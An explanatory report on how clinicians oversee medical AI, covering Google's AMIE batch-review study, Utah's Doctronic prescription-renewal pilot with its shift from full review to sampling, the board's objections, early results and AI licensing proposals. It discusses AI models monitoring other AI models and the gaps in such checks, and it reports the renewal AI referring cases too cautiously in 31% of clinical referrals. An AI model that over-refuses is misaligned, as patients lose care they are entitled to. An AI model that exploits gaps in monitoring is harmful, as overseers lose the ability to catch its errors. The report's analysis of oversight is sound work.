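Software can also check other software. Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, promised the state that a language model would review every conversation for unsafe or inconsistent advice. This is cheap and covers every patient, but the second model may miss the same mistakes as the first, so somebody still has to audit it.

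### Supervising in batches

A physician can also review every case later, in batches, without having met the patients. Google tested this with a version of AMIE, its experimental diagnostic chatbot. This version interviews patients by text but is not allowed to give them individual medical advice. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, AMIE drafts a note, a diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

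*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. The supervising physicians did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had done the interview.

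| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Supervisor approved the message to the patient, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

Supervising AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text. That comparison uses times from an earlier study, and patients don't usually consult doctors by text, so the time saved in an ordinary clinic could be quite different.

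Independent physicians judged that the supervisors' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. This is to be expected when the AI is better at the task than its reviewer, and it makes the purpose of the review unclear. The supervisors could still stop a case that lacked enough information, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care.

The study's design probably favors AMIE somewhat. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, acknowledge that it likely underestimates clinicians, who don't normally interview patients by text without being allowed to advise them. But AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and the supervisor would probably have even less to correct with a newer one.

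### How Utah's prescription pilot works

In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let AI renew prescriptions, in a pilot with Doctronic. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). All the parties had signed it in October 2025, despite its title. The pilot covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a dose.

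A patient proves their identity online and photographs the prescription label or bottle, and the software looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and overdue blood tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the software recommends renewal. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, it refers the patient to a physician. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician at any point.

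The agreement combines this selective review with a gradual move from full review to sampling:

| Phase | Renewals | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state has since tightened the first phase. Physicians must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move on, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office must also approve the move. It has removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

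Even 250 reviews can't rule out rare errors. If the AI makes a serious mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, there is a 78% chance that physicians will see none in the first 250. A group may also contain very different drugs. The agreement lists a single cardiovascular class. If the state uses groups that broad, the 250 reviews could be mostly of common blood pressure tablets, with hardly any of furosemide, a heart failure drug that can disturb a patient's potassium level.

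### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", such as adjusting the dose or noticing a new interaction. They also objected that nobody had told them about the agreement until the pilot was running. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, said officials had in effect told members they had no say.

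The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials said a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that practising specialists had vetted the plan, that the board's role was advisory, and that its members were welcome to examine the data.

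This was a good reason not to stop the first phase. But the state was relying on a check that the pilot is meant to remove, so its defense did not really address the board's main worry, which was renewal without a physician.

Others sided with the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, warned that human review would become occasional and that busy physicians might rubber-stamp the outputs they did see. It wanted boards to require records of when clinicians override AI. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight. The state later formed a joint working group with the board, though it probably should have done so before the launch.

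### What the pilot has found

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

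In May, the state published figures for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31% of the clinical referrals.

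The 97% figure is generous because only one of two physicians had to approve, so a second opinion would have raised it even if that opinion were worthless. At that rate, neither physician was satisfied with the information the AI had collected for about 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals. In the first phase, these patients get a further check. If physicians reviewed only 10% of renewals, they would see about three of the 30, and the other 27 would go to the pharmacy. Most of those 27 would probably do no harm, since Doctronic analyzed its early disagreements with physicians and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst.

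The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. In a presentation titled *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah told the medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible comparison, but a physician who has already seen the AI's recommendation may be more inclined to agree with it. The state has started an independent evaluation.

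A reviewer also can't catch an error caused by information the AI never received. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease, the AI and the physician may both approve the drug based on the same incomplete history. Better access to the patient's existing medical record may do more for safety than a second reviewer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined in May whether to require such access, and the office later listed better record access among its improvements to the pilot.

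### More pilots in October

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

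Some newer pilots go beyond renewals. Nolla Health's AI is allowed to diagnose mild acne in adults and prescribe creams. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The pilot can move to weekly checks of prescriptions already issued once the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and followed every rule about whom it must not treat, over hundreds of cases. After that, physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions a month. Any severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns every prescription to human review.

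These terms are better than Doctronic's original ones, which listed what to measure but set no pass mark. Acne is also a sensible choice, because the wrong cream usually causes only minor problems. The state is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

### Responsibility, trust and workload

The alternatives affect the people involved in different ways. Apart from the 40%, the entries below are judgements, not measurements.

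| Alternative | Who is responsible for a missed error | Patients' trust | Clinicians' workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of risky cases | The clinician for cases they see, and otherwise whoever chose the rule | Fairly safe if patients can always ask for a person | Much lower, but the easy cases disappear |
| Random audit | Mainly the hospital or company | At risk unless patients know that most outputs go unread | About 90% lower with a 10% sample |
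| System monitoring | The hospital or company | Depends on trust in the institution, which is often low | Very low for clinicians, higher for analysts |
| Batch review | The supervising physician | Close to ordinary care, though patient and physician may never meet | About 40% lower in Google's simulation |

It seems fair to hold an institution responsible when it decides how much checking to pay for. Utah has not quite done this, because every AI renewal carries the name of a physician, who in the later phases may never have seen it. Under the Doctronic agreement, the state won't discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue. The company must also insure itself or buy malpractice cover, so a patient could probably get compensation. But the named physician could still become a liability sink, legally responsible for a decision they had no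 part in. Utah's draft law would make it easier to sue the company directly.

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who advises Utah on healthcare AI, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a wrong renewal injures someone. In her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she also warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Sampling makes this more dangerous because fewer people are checking the tool's output when it changes.

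Patients in Utah learn at the start that they are dealing with AI, and they can ask for a physician. This is honest, and it gives people the option of human judgement, which they tell pollsters they want. It would be more honest to also tell patients whether a physician will see their prescription renewal before they take the tablets.

Sampling would save physicians the most time. If each check takes two minutes, reviewing 1,000 prescription renewals takes about 33 hours, while reviewing a 10% sample takes just over three. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz hopes such savings will let each doctor manage thousands more patients. Those doctors would spend their days on cases the AI couldn't handle, which is more interesting but much more tiring than approving blood pressure tablets.

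### Whether to license AI as a provider

If no clinician reviews an AI service's output, a state could license the service itself. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, proposes this in its model law, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The company that runs the service would hold the licence. The highest level of licence would let an AI diagnose patients and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances without a person checking each case. Scribes and ordinary decision support would not need a licence. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced their own licensing bills.

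A company would normally start with a two-year provisional licence, under which the state could limit its patients or require physicians to confirm its decisions. The company would get a full licence after showing that it performed at least as well as human clinicians. It would have to carry insurance, keep a copy of each version of its software for two years, and tell patients that no human routinely oversees their care.

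The institute argues that patients already use unregulated chatbots, and that waiting months for a doctor also harms them. The state could at least revoke a licence, and a company that held one would find it harder to argue, as HeartWise did in Alabama, that it is not a health care provider.

Other parts of the model law favour companies. It caps damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, when the least is known about the software's mistakes. If officials miss the decision deadline, the company automatically gets a temporary licence once it swears it meets the minimum requirements. Any new rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do would need six votes on a nine-member board, so four members could block it. The institute presents the six-vote requirement as protection against doctors who want to keep out competition. That is a real risk, but companies also have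 a financial interest in the rules.

The American Medical Association takes the opposite view. In November 2026 it announced a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The model law creates a new kind of provider instead of licensing AI as a physician, but an AI that diagnoses and prescribes alone is still doing a physician's work, so the two positions conflict.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, wants AI to meet common standards before it practises, much as doctors train and pass exams. Utah's AI office has suggested to the medical board a similar process, in which the FDA evaluates the AI before it enters a "digital residency" under state supervision.

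When a state licenses a doctor, it relies on an exam that samples the doctor's knowledge, and it assumes that the doctor won't change much by next year. AI software is different because a company can change it overnight, and any new mistake will then reach every patient in the same situation. A licence for AI would therefore have to cover one version and one task, and require new tests after major changes. A state could reasonably license a service to renew prescriptions for blood pressure tablets after independent physicians had audited several thousand of its renewals. Much less evidence supports a general licence to diagnose and treat.
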